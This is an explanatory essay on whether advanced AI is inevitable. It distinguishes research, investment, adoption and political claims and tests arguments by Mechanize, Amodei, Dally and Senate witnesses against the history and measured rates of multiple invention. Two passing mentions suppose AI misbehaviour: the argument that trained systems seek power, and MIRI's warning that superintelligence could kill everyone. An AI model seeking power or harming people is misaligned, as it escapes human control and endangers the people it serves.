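# Is AI inevitable? The technical and the economic versions of the claim

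## What does it mean to call AI inevitable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, programming or reading X-rays. To call AI inevitable is to claim that these systems will become very capable and spread through working life whatever anyone decides. People who make this claim usually mean systems more capable than the products already on sale, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far outdo them.

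If no decision can keep a technology from arriving, a law against it is wasted effort and governments should prepare for it instead. If some decisions can prevent it, or at least delay it for decades, such a law is worth considering. But calling AI inevitable can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support the others.

### Three claims

Technical inevitability, or the research claim, means that researchers will reach the capability no matter who does the work, because the necessary knowledge and tools accumulate. It implies that if the inventors of an important method for training AI had all gone into banking, another group would have found the method before long, since the earlier papers were public and computer chips kept getting cheaper.

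Economic inevitability is the claim that profit and competition will bring about AI. It has two parts. The investment claim is that expected profit and rivalry will make some company or state pay to build advanced AI, so if one company's board refuses to spend ten billion dollars on a larger model, a competitor or a foreign government will spend it instead. The adoption claim is that once AI works, competition will force businesses to use it, which will disrupt work. On this view, an insurer that keeps its claims staff while its rivals use software to process claims at a tenth of the cost will either switch or lose its customers.

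One of these claims can be true of a technology while another is false, as with early mechanical calculators. The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine, a machine to compute and print mathematical tables by repeated addition, and won British government funding for it in 1822. The government stopped paying in 1842. By then Babbage had spent over £17,000, ten times the intended sum, without finishing the engine, according to the Whipple Museum's *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine*.

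In 1985, London's Science Museum set out to test whether Babbage's machine could have been built in his time, using his drawings for a later and simpler design, Difference Engine No. 2. The builders used modern manufacturing methods but kept within the precision that Babbage could have achieved. They finished the calculating section in 1991 and the printer in 2002, and the 8,000-part machine works. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that precision was not what defeated Babbage, and that politics, economics and personalities had as much to do with the failure as technology. The engine could have been built, but its funder gave up on it.

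Two Swedes, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, completed a difference engine derived from Babbage's design. They sold one for £1,000 to an observatory in Albany, New York, where it arrived in 1857 and stood largely unused, according to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*. A second went to the General Register Office in London, which used it for a set of life-expectancy tables in 1864, but the machine was temperamental and the hoped-for savings never came. Both Scheutzes died bankrupt. The research succeeded and somebody paid, but hardly anybody wanted the result. One case doesn't show how often one claim holds without the others, and AI may yet satisfy all three, but the case does show that each claim needs its own evidence.

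### What the claim has to specify

"AI is inevitable" is too incomplete to be true or false. Anyone who wants to test it has to know which outcome is meant, by what date, across which range of human choices, and whether "someone" will bring it about or "we" will. A simple formula holds these together:

*Outcome O is inevitable by time T, relative to a set of choices C, if the probability of O by T is close to 1 under every choice in C.*

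In symbols, the claim is that P(O by T | c) ≥ 1 − ε for every choice c in C, where O is the outcome, T is the deadline, and ε is a small number such as 0.05. A later T or a vaguer O makes the claim easier to satisfy. A larger C makes it harder, because the inequality must also hold for each added choice.

Whether a technology is inevitable depends on how the outcome is described. A blog post titled *technological inevitability* (2008) rejects the idea of inevitability by pointing to technologies that never fully developed, including the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. These are good counterexamples to the claim that a particular design will win or that a particular society will adopt a machine, but weak ones to the claim that somebody will get the capability. Betamax lost to a rival format, but people still recorded television at home, and later societies used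 water mills heavily.

An outcome is inevitable only if it occurs under every choice, so even a confident forecast does not make it inevitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 2% chance of agreeing on an enforced halt to AI development, and that the chance of AGI by 2040 is 20% with the halt and 99% without it. A forecaster should then put AGI by 2040 at about 97% (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.20). AGI by 2040 is very likely in this example because governments are unlikely to choose the halt, but it is not inevitable relative to any set of choices that includes the halt. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) draw a related distinction among people who expect AI to transform society, between "strong" believers, who hold that the transformation must come, and "weak" believers, who hold that it probably will.

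A defender of inevitability can fairly reply that choices nobody will make should not count. But the dispute is then about which choices are realistic, a political question that no measurement of AI progress can settle.

The range of realistic choices also changes over time. The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most latitude when a technology first appears, before equipment, investment and habit make the early decisions hard to change. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) cites this passage as a reason to study the US Senate's early hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024. If Winner is right, an outcome that is avoidable in one decade can be close to inevitable in the next, partly because people treated it as inevitable when they could still have avoided it.

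Whether an outcome is inevitable also depends on who is choosing. The British government could decide whether to pay for Babbage's engine but not whether anyone would build a difference engine, and it ended up buying a Swedish one. Similarly, if ten companies can each build a given AI system, no one of them can prevent it by abstaining, and "if we don't, someone else will" may be true for every one of them. But all ten together, or a government with authority over them, might still be able to prevent it. In that case, the set C contains joint choices as well as single ones.

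### How "eventually" becomes "soon"

The date is the easiest of the four to leave out, and Borretti's essay *On Inevitability* (2026) attributes much bad reasoning to its omission. Without a date, "inevitable" covers the entire future, and over a long enough period almost anything will happen, including human extinction. Someone can accept that humans are unlikely to be the dominant intelligence in a million years without accepting any claim about this decade. Yet people often argue that because superintelligence is coming anyway, it may as well come today. Borretti observes that nobody treats the certainty of eventual death as a reason to die now.

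Borretti's remedy is to attach a number of years to "inevitable". An outcome is "n-inevitable" if it is inevitable within n years, so someone might claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI is 10-inevitable.

Some arithmetic shows how much the number changes. Suppose an invention has a constant 2% chance of arriving in any given year, so that its probability of arriving within n years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That comes to 18% within 10 years, 64% within 50 and 98% within 200. The invention is 200-inevitable and, on a ten-year view, unlikely. Now suppose some policy halves the yearly chance to 1%. The invention still arrives in the end, but the average wait goes from 50 years to 100. People may be unable to change whether something happens and still have a large say in when. (The chance of a real technology arriving is seldom constant, and with AI it has plainly been rising.)

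Borretti then denies that AGI is 5-inevitable or ASI 10-inevitable. The essay counts two frontier companies (those able to build the most capable models), both in one city and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on each small step forward. Borretti argues that an industry this centralised can be regulated. The count is too low, since Google is close behind, but the argument depends only on the number being small. Borretti has now moved from dates to the claim that C contains a feasible choice, regulation, under which the probability falls. This will not persuade a critic who thinks regulation is politically hopeless.

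The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is a careful "eventually" claim. It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or people might never develop the one technology that would provide it. In the formula's terms, the conjecture has no T, and its C covers every choice short of ending research. Bostrom adds that having a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all. So even if the conjecture is true, it supports only the research claim, not a forecast for 2030.

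A claim with a date has the advantage that it can be proved wrong. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was wrong, since progress in 2025 was fast but still finite.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, made a better-grounded kind of claim about timing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks (programs that learn from examples) long before those ideas had much effect, because computing power cost too much. If the ideas had come late, computing would have been cheap enough for any doctoral student to stumble on them. The breakthrough therefore could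 not have come earlier, because computing was too expensive, and was unlikely to come much later, because so many people could experiment. This argument works for discoveries that a student can make on affordable machines, but it is less convincing for anything that shows up only in the most expensive training runs.

### Technological determinism and its critics

The dispute is much older than AI. Technological determinism covers views that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both. Karl Marx gave the best-known version, that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner analyzed the remark more than a century later.

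Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, began by arguing that technology follows a roughly fixed sequence. Different people often make the same invention at about the same time. Advances look incremental, since nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or attempted atomic power in 1700. Scientists can also often broadly predict what will be possible decades ahead. Heilbroner thought this evidence made the idea plausible but fell well short of proving it. The underlying reasons were more solid. An age cannot build what it does not know how to build, and a machine also needs other industries that can make its parts. James Watt, for example, understood steam but struggled to get a piston to fit its cylinder.

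Heilbroner's claim, though, is about the order in which technologies develop, not when they develop, and it applies only to societies that want productive technology. Nuclear power cannot come before electricity, but a country with electricity need not build reactors. Heilbroner also accepted that rewards steer invention. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then in England, but failed to take root in either for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive.

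Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism" on the question of whether machines determine the social order. He argued that a technology strongly shapes the workforce and the chain of command that production requires, but influences politics much less. His essay ends by treating determinism as the problem of one historical period, in which market societies have unleashed technical change but not yet built the means to control it. On that reading, technology looks autonomous because of how a society is organised, which the society could change.

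Other writers went further. Winner described technology as autonomous, and the American critic Lewis Mumford wrote about "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. The French thinker Jacques Ellul held that people still choose, but under pressure from *la technique*, the demand for whatever works best.

Later sociologists looked for this force in the historical record and found people making decisions. The founding text of social constructivism is Pinch and Bijker's *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984). They use "interpretative flexibility" to mean that one object can be different things to different groups, and "closure" to mean the point at which the disagreement ends and a design settles. A standard case is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. As *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes the method, the historian considers the machine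 from the point of view of its makers, its young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who hated cycling. The modern bicycle came out of the disagreement among these groups, and nobody in 1870 could have deduced it from the laws of mechanics. By 1994, historians who had closely studied the origins of technologies generally held that technologies are social products, open to democratic control (Smith, in *Does Technology Drive History?*, a collection of essays on the dispute).

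Critics now make the same case about AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, writes of a "path" to AGI, a word that implies the destination existed before anyone chose to pursue it. This is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it leaves open whether AGI is coming, since people can state a true forecast in loaded language.

Dafoe found in graduate school that scholars used the word "determinism" mainly to dismiss one another. In 2015 he divided technological determinism into distinct claims, several of which a constructivist could accept. "Technological politics" is the view that people pursue political ends through design, as when planners gave Paris straight boulevards that let cavalry reach a riot. "Technological momentum" means that a system becomes hard to change once people have invested money in it. American cities built around the car,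 for example, are hard to rebuild for walking. Winner describes a third view, in which society drifts through unintended consequences and neither structure nor choice is in control. The most ambitious claims concern long-run trends that seem to persist whoever is in charge, such as the steady growth in civilisations' energy use.

Dafoe mainly argues that which side looks right tends to depend on the scale of analysis. Scholars who study meetings, workshops and individual inventors mostly conclude that people decided the outcome, while those who study centuries mostly attribute it to structural forces. Both can be correct, just as wind explains the ripples on a pond and the Moon explains the tides. An expert on ripples would be wrong to dismiss the Moon's effect because nobody had yet found out how it pulls on water. A long-run pattern still needs a mechanism, and Dafoe proposes military and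 economic competition.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar division for AI, treating determinism as useful for identifying hard physical limits and likely routes of progress, but weak on the institutions and people who might alter those routes. However, AI fits this scheme awkwardly. Whether machines ever match human thought seems to be a question for historians who study change over centuries. But if AGI is only years away, a few companies and governments will make the important decisions in that time, and constructivists have usually had the stronger argument about periods that short.

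## Which of these claims do people make?

People who call AI inevitable rarely say whether they mean the research, the investment or the adoption claim. One way to find out is to ask what would make each premise of their argument false. A research premise is false if the method stalls, an investment premise if nobody will pay, and an adoption premise if employers can do without the product. Many of the arguments also depend on the political premise that governments cannot stop or slow the work even if they try.

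### The case for full automation

Mechanize is a start-up that aims to automate all human work. Writing for the company, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument goes roughly like this, with the kind of premise in brackets:

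1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, in a "tech tree" that nobody designed. Nobody can build a telescope before learning to grind lenses. (Research)
2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and often several people make the same invention. (Research)
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution. (Research, with some adoption)
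4. Societies can hold back a technology if a substitute works nearly as well, or if its advantages take generations to arrive. (Politics)
5. If a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", efforts to prevent its development fail. (Politics, resting on investment)
6. AI is such a technology, because a machine can in principle do any task and a country that refuses AI will fall far behind. (Research and adoption)
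7. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them. (Adoption)
8. So full automation will come, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

The paper gives the most space to the first three steps. For step 2, it lists inventions that two people made independently, such as the telephone and the jet engine. It also uses Nvidia's revenue to infer that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But the chips existed because customers had bought them, so the example depends on somebody having been willing to pay.

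For step 3, they point out that the Aztecs, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies much like Spain's. But the Aztecs had no steel or carts when Cortés arrived, so convergence evidently allows for delays of thousands of years.

The argument changes between steps 3 and 5. It starts with a claim about all technologies, that humanity will develop roughly the same ones in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. The authors themselves raise two familiar cases against this claim. Countries around the world stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They answer that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil and gas could do the same job. They admit that cloning looks like a real counterexample, but say that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and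 that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

With those exceptions, the claim covers only technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages. It has also changed from a claim about how inventions arise to one about whether bans work. Nobody was trying to stop Alexander Graham Bell from inventing the telephone, so its history is not evidence about bans.

The evidence for step 5 is four historical cases. Nuclear weapons are the best of them, since several countries built and kept them despite international efforts to limit their spread. The other three fit less well. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press and failed to contain Protestantism, but they were trying to control printing rather than give it up. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery to keep its own advantage. The US government gave up its restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s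 because the software spread over the internet, but copying a program costs almost nothing, whereas training a frontier model takes a data centre full of chips.

Step 5 is also easy to protect from counterexamples. Whenever a society gives up a technology, a defender can reply that its advantages were not quick or overwhelming enough. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to decide which technologies qualify before looking at what happened to them. AI would probably qualify, given the gains that companies and governments expect from it.

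Step 7 rests on a thought experiment about cleaning rooms. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. This shows that full automation can expand without more workers, but not that the robots would cost less than the cleaners. The authors also accept that AI will mostly assist people in the short run.

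They also concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", so they don't say when their conclusion will come true. They argue separately for hurrying, because they judge that the cures and wealth from full automation would far outweigh the downsides. A reader who accepts all eight steps but expects greater downsides would have reason to seek the delay that they concede may be possible.

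### Why a halt might be "untenable"

*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), a long essay about risk by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reaches a similar conclusion in a few sentences near the end. It is more precise than most about the outcome, defining "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei sees a very strong chance, though not a certainty, that it will arrive within a few years. He calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable" and gives four reasons.

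The first is a research premise: the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. Amodei thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor, or perhaps from the control of fire. We can't infer much about the 2020s from a claim that would already have been true so long ago. The recipe is also expensive, because "raw computation" on this scale requires chips and power stations that somebody has to finance.

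The second ground is that rivals are close behind. If one company holds back, others will build the system nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. The third is the technology's enormous economic and military value, which gives those rivals their motive. Both of these grounds are investment premises. The fourth, a political one, is that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt, so Amodei does not see how anyone could persuade authoritarian governments to stop.

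These grounds apply to pauses by larger and larger groups. The existence of close rivals is enough to argue that a pause by one company would fail, and the existence of authoritarian competitors is enough to argue the same about a pause by all the democracies. If the authoritarian states joined the agreement, the argument would also have to claim that nobody could enforce it, because high stakes alone don't rule out a treaty that each side can check. That claim is a judgement about diplomacy and inspection, and it could change without any change in the technology.

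Amodei then describes a way to get "slight moderation". Democracies could deny authoritarian states chips and the equipment to make them, which would slow those states for a few years. The democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully, under common legal rules for their own companies. This plan is in slight tension with the idea that AI almost emerges by itself, since it relies on a few countries being able to withhold something needed to build it. The two don't contradict each other, because withholding chips from a rival takes much less cooperation than verifying that everyone has stopped. But on Amodei's account, governments do have some control over the pace.

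American policymakers had largely rejected even these measures. Amodei blames the trillions of dollars a year at stake, which he says make it very hard for a civilisation to restrain AI at all, and he calls this "the trap". By September 2026 he was himself calling for a slowdown, so he evidently did not think the political outcome was settled.

Elsewhere in the essay he is much harder on claims of inevitability. He calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom both false and self-fulfilling. He also criticises the argument that trained systems must end up seeking power, saying that neat stories about incentives often turn out wrong. The argument that nobody can stop AI is also a story about incentives. In its favour, it concerns companies and governments, whose behaviour people have observed for much longer than that of AI systems.

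Amodei gives different timetables for AI's capabilities and its adoption. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and to be capable of doing most or all jobs in well under five. He argues that large firms are slow to change but that this will only delay the disruption, because start-ups will either help them adopt AI or take their business.

Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, made a conditional research claim. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech in Berkeley, Clark (2025) said he saw no technical obstacles ahead and that the technology would keep advancing "as long as we give it the resources it needs". Those resources were tens of billions of dollars that year, with hundreds of billions to follow the next. Clark did not say the money was bound to keep coming, and he expected public alarm to make much more drastic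 policies possible.

### What senators heard

Lawmakers have heard some of these arguments. Leach looked for recurring themes in the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. The three dominant ideas were that AI has tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

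Leach gives representative quotations for each idea rather than counts, so the study shows that witnesses and senators used the language of inevitability but not how often. Leach also says ten of the sixteen participants were industry representatives, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses.

William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made the plainest statement. In September 2023 he told US senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because researchers publish their algorithms and anyone can send software across the world. PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reports that he also said no country or company controls a chokepoint in AI development. He said a model fits on a USB drive and a data centre anywhere can train one. But he accepted that governments could regulate how people deploy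 and use AI.

About a week earlier, Gordon (2023), in *U.S. should use Nvidia’s powerful chips as a ‘chokepoint’ to force adoption*, had reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wanted Washington to use Nvidia's chips to make other countries accept rules on AI. Dally had a commercial reason to disagree, but he was right about models that already exist, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Dally's argument is much weaker for the next frontier model, which somebody still has to train on a very large number of chips.

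Other witnesses relied on different premises. Leach acknowledges that OpenAI's Sam Altman never told the senators that AI was inevitable. Altman described two options: releasing AI gradually so that society could adjust, or building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach objects that this leaves out the option of not building it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". This is a clear example of the investment claim, but Russell evidently thought that people could resist the pull, because he had signed an open letter that year asking AI companies to pause training their largest models for at least six months.

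At the same hearing, in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He reasoned that AI had become a gold rush, with hardly anyone enforcing rules. Leach takes this to mean that Blumenthal had accepted technological inevitability and ruled out any law that would slow AI or meaningfully shape it.

The first half of that reading is fair about a pause, although Blumenthal's reasons were money and missing rules, not the progress of research. The second half goes too far. In *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a press release from his office about that hearing, he warns of what AI will do "if we don't do something to control it". The gold rush came up again in September 2024, in Tech Policy Press' transcript *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*. The speaker is evidently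 Blumenthal, since he refers to joint work with Senator Blackburn on online safety. He was encouraged by testimony that it was not too late to act, and this time he gave the gold rush as his reason for Congress to move quickly.

Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as so fragile that strict rules might stall it. These claims can be consistent if the first is about whether *somebody* will build AI and the second is about whether American companies will. Dally's worry about preserving the US lead fits that reading. But a witness who argues this way has shown only that strict rules could make one country lose its lead, not that rules are useless.

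### What critics make of the rhetoric

Some critics focus more on how people use the claim than on whether it is true. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI lends AI a "veneer of inevitability", since if one company doesn't achieve it, another supposedly will. This gives governments an excuse not to regulate and investors a reason to keep putting money in. On this account, the investment claim is partly self-fulfilling. People invest because they expect AGI, and their money makes AGI more likely.

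However, belief and money are not always enough to make AI research succeed. AI Now describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the US government spent a billion dollars on AI, partly because it feared competition from Japan. The research did not meet the programme's own goals.

Other critics have examined what executives write. *The Compulsory Imaginary* is a close reading of two essays from 2024, one by Altman of about a thousand words and one by Amodei about ten times as long. It identifies a technique it calls "teleological naturalization", presenting a series of human decisions as the next stage of history. Altman sums up years of research, rival methods and investment in three words, "deep learning worked". The phrase leaves out everyone who chose to pay for the work, but it is a fair summary of a scientific result. The study covers only two texts and has no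 evidence on whether they persuaded readers.

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded a larger sample of 14 texts sentence by sentence. Seven AI executives and investors published them between 2017 and 2025. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. The code for the second idea covers technology as the "essential, primary, or inevitable" engine of progress, so a text could fit it without calling AI inevitable. The seven writers also differed widely. Five became more enthusiastic over time, while Suleyman became less so after the launch of ChatGPT and wrote about containing AI.

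People outside industry do this too. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three manifestos and find determinism in all of them. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Another, by the investor Marc Andreessen, celebrates technology and markets. The third is by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies present harms to marginalised groups. In their reading, MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality, with each outcome depending on whether people adopt the author's remedy.

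MIRI wants an international agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence, and DAIR defends the right to refuse to build harmful systems. Both predict what will happen unless somebody intervenes, and both are trying to get somebody to intervene. Barnett and his co-authors predict that intervention will fail, and only that kind of prediction is a claim of inevitability in the sense that matters for policy.

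In the 80,000 Hours interview, Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind agreed with critics that describing AGI as certain to arrive can deprive citizens of the chance to imagine something else. But he replied that people trying to shape history should not have "a naive model of what's possible". In his view, history is not simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because a system can resist attempts to change it, sometimes with equal force. He argued that technology may only create an option, but military and economic competition then forces societies to take it. He concluded that campaigners should therefore focus their efforts where they will have a lasting effect.

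Dafoe's reply leaves open which efforts the system will resist, which is the point in dispute. It also works less well when the claim of inevitability is about politics, because senators' expectations affect whether Congress passes a pause, though not whether researchers can build a system. A senator who declines to propose a pause because they think it will never pass helps to keep one from passing.

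### Which premise carries the weight

Most of these statements combine two or more claims. To find the premise each conclusion depends on most, we can test whether the conclusion still follows when that premise is false and the speaker's other premises are true. For example, if inspectors could reliably enforce a worldwide halt, Amodei's recipe would be just as simple and the prize just as large, but stopping would no longer be untenable.

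| Statement | Kinds of premise | Premise that carries the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues: nobody can prevent advanced AI | Research, investment, politics | Bans fail against quick, overwhelming advantages (politics) |
| Barnett and colleagues: AI will do nearly all jobs | The same, plus adoption | AI that replaces workers beats AI that helps them (adoption) |
| Amodei: a halt is untenable | Research, investment, politics | Nobody can enforce a halt on authoritarian states (politics) |
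| Clark: AI will go very far | Research, investment | Companies keep supplying the resources (investment) |
| Dally: the genie is out of the bottle | Research, politics | Nobody controls a chokepoint (politics) |
| Blumenthal: a pause won't happen | Investment, politics | Nobody will police the gold rush (politics) |
| Dafoe: competition forces societies through the door | Investment, adoption | Groups that refuse a useful technology lose out to those that use it (adoption) |

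All seven conclusions also assume that the technology will work, so a reader who expects research to stall can reject them for that reason alone. But accepting the research claim in full does not establish any of them. Four depend on what governments can or will do, and Barnett and his co-authors devote the most space to evidence about how inventions arise, which does not bear on that question.

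## Would others make the same discoveries anyway?

The history of invention is the main evidence for the research claim, though it is little help in judging whether a ban would work. Sociologists call it multiple discovery when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. If this keeps happening, then none of the discoverers was indispensable.

### Lists of coincidences

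In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", an article that listed all the parallel discoveries they could find from 1420 to 1901 (Kelly 2010). The list had 148 entries, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*, and they thought further research would make it considerably longer. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

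The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that multiple discovery is the normal case and that a "singleton", a discovery only one person makes, is the exception that needs explaining. He gathered 261 examples of multiple discovery, by the count in Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, a singleton is usually a discovery that rivals would also have made if they hadn't read the published result and stopped work. Merton thought scientists' anxiety about being first showed that they knew rivals were close. Merton (1963) also lists inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists who had independently noticed the pattern of multiple discovery over the previous century and a half.

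None of this shows what share of discoveries are duplicated, because nobody had counted the discoveries with only one author. A list of 148 duplicates would cover most of 200 discoveries but a tiny fraction of two million. Merton's argument about singletons has a different weakness. If every singleton is a multiple that somebody cut short, no number of singletons could count against the theory.

### Attempts to measure a rate

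Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, looked for studies that start from a whole population of ideas and count the duplicates. The rates of duplication he reports in *How common is independent discovery?* are low.

Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians in 1966. 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average respondent was halfway through their project, the risk per project was about 2.5%. The two figures are compatible, since a scientist with a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

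Structural biology offers better data, because researchers who work out the shape of a protein normally deposit their model in a shared databank, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on the same protein, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. A third study tracked new technical words in evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 words that caught on, 197 (5.6%) entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true figure is nearer 2–3%, because one author may have written several of those papers.

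The rate looks even lower for patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else filed first, so the patent office held a formal contest when two applicants described the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these contests between 1998 and 2014, equal to 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed over a similar period. The figure is probably too low, because inventors who know that someone beat them have little reason to file. In INSEAD Knowledge, Michaël Bikard notes that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for an invention. Clancy also estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions within the following decade, based on how often examiners cite an old patent when they reject a new application.

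These rates count against a general version of the research claim. Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. Clancy thinks it plausible that nobody would reproduce most papers or patents within two decades if you erased them from history.

### Why important ideas attract duplicates

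But AI is an unusual research topic because scientists expect it to matter, and they crowd into such topics. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations each protein would bring, using only what a scientist could have known before starting. The more promising proteins drew more teams, and the most popular cluster drew nearly 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

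More competitors make a large difference over time. If someone else has a 10% chance each year of finding an important idea, the chance that nobody has found it after 20 years is 12%. The 10% is Clancy's illustration, and nobody has measured it. He concludes that if the central ideas of human knowledge were lost, people would find them again, but many lesser ideas would stay lost.

Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, started instead with well-known inventions. He took about 190 made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked into the history of each. He found some kind of parallel effort in 105 cases (55%), and in 72 (38%) at least two people had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The proportions varied little from decade to decade or between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

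The 38% figure is more useful for the research claim. The 55% includes people who only described an idea that could plausibly have worked, such as the physicist Julius Lilienfeld, who patented a kind of transistor in 1926 when nobody had materials good enough to build it. It also includes serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's attempt to make ammonia under high pressure. Potter had to make many judgement calls, especially about whether one inventor had copied another, and he generally accepted historians' judgement that two efforts were independent. The other 62% of inventions did not necessarily depend on one person, since some probably had no second inventor because the first had already solved the problem.

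Potter gives two reasons why famous inventions have so many inventors. A new scientific result suggests the same uses to many people. For example, once people understood electricity, many tried to use it to send signals, turn motors and make light. Serious problems also attract many people, who draw on the same materials and tools. Rust cost industry a lot of money, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

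Everyone now knows that AI is important, so its main problems should also attract duplicate discoveries, and they do. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of its models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture in computer science that certain logic problems take exponentially longer to solve as they grow (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

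The case that others would make the same discoveries is weakest for ideas whose importance nobody sees until they work. Clancy expects few people to be working on such an idea, so if one of them gives up, it may be a long time before anybody else tries. Potter is less worried, because his list includes discoveries that people recognised as important only later, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate is still high. He admits this is weak evidence, since he didn't calculate a separate rate for those discoveries.

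### How long inventions wait

Potter has also tried to estimate how soon inventions arrive. For *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026), he asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, when a skilled team in a well-equipped workshop of the period could first have built each invention within five years. The team could experiment but could not make new scientific discoveries. For 166 of the 190 inventions, the model gave both the earliest plausible date, with some luck, and the date by which several teams would probably have managed it.

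In results reprinted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, the second date was no more than 50 years before the actual date of invention for 90% of the inventions. For the 60 inventions made after 1900, the gap was never more than 50 years, and for three quarters of them it was ten years or less. The average gap to the earliest plausible date, though, was more than a century for 30 of the 166 inventions and more than a thousand years for eight.

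Potter calls these figures an AI's best guesses, though he checked a sample of the model's factual claims and found about 97% accurate. A larger problem is that the list includes only inventions that exist. It omits anything that people could have built in 1900 but still hadn't built by 1970, so these figures probably understate the typical wait.

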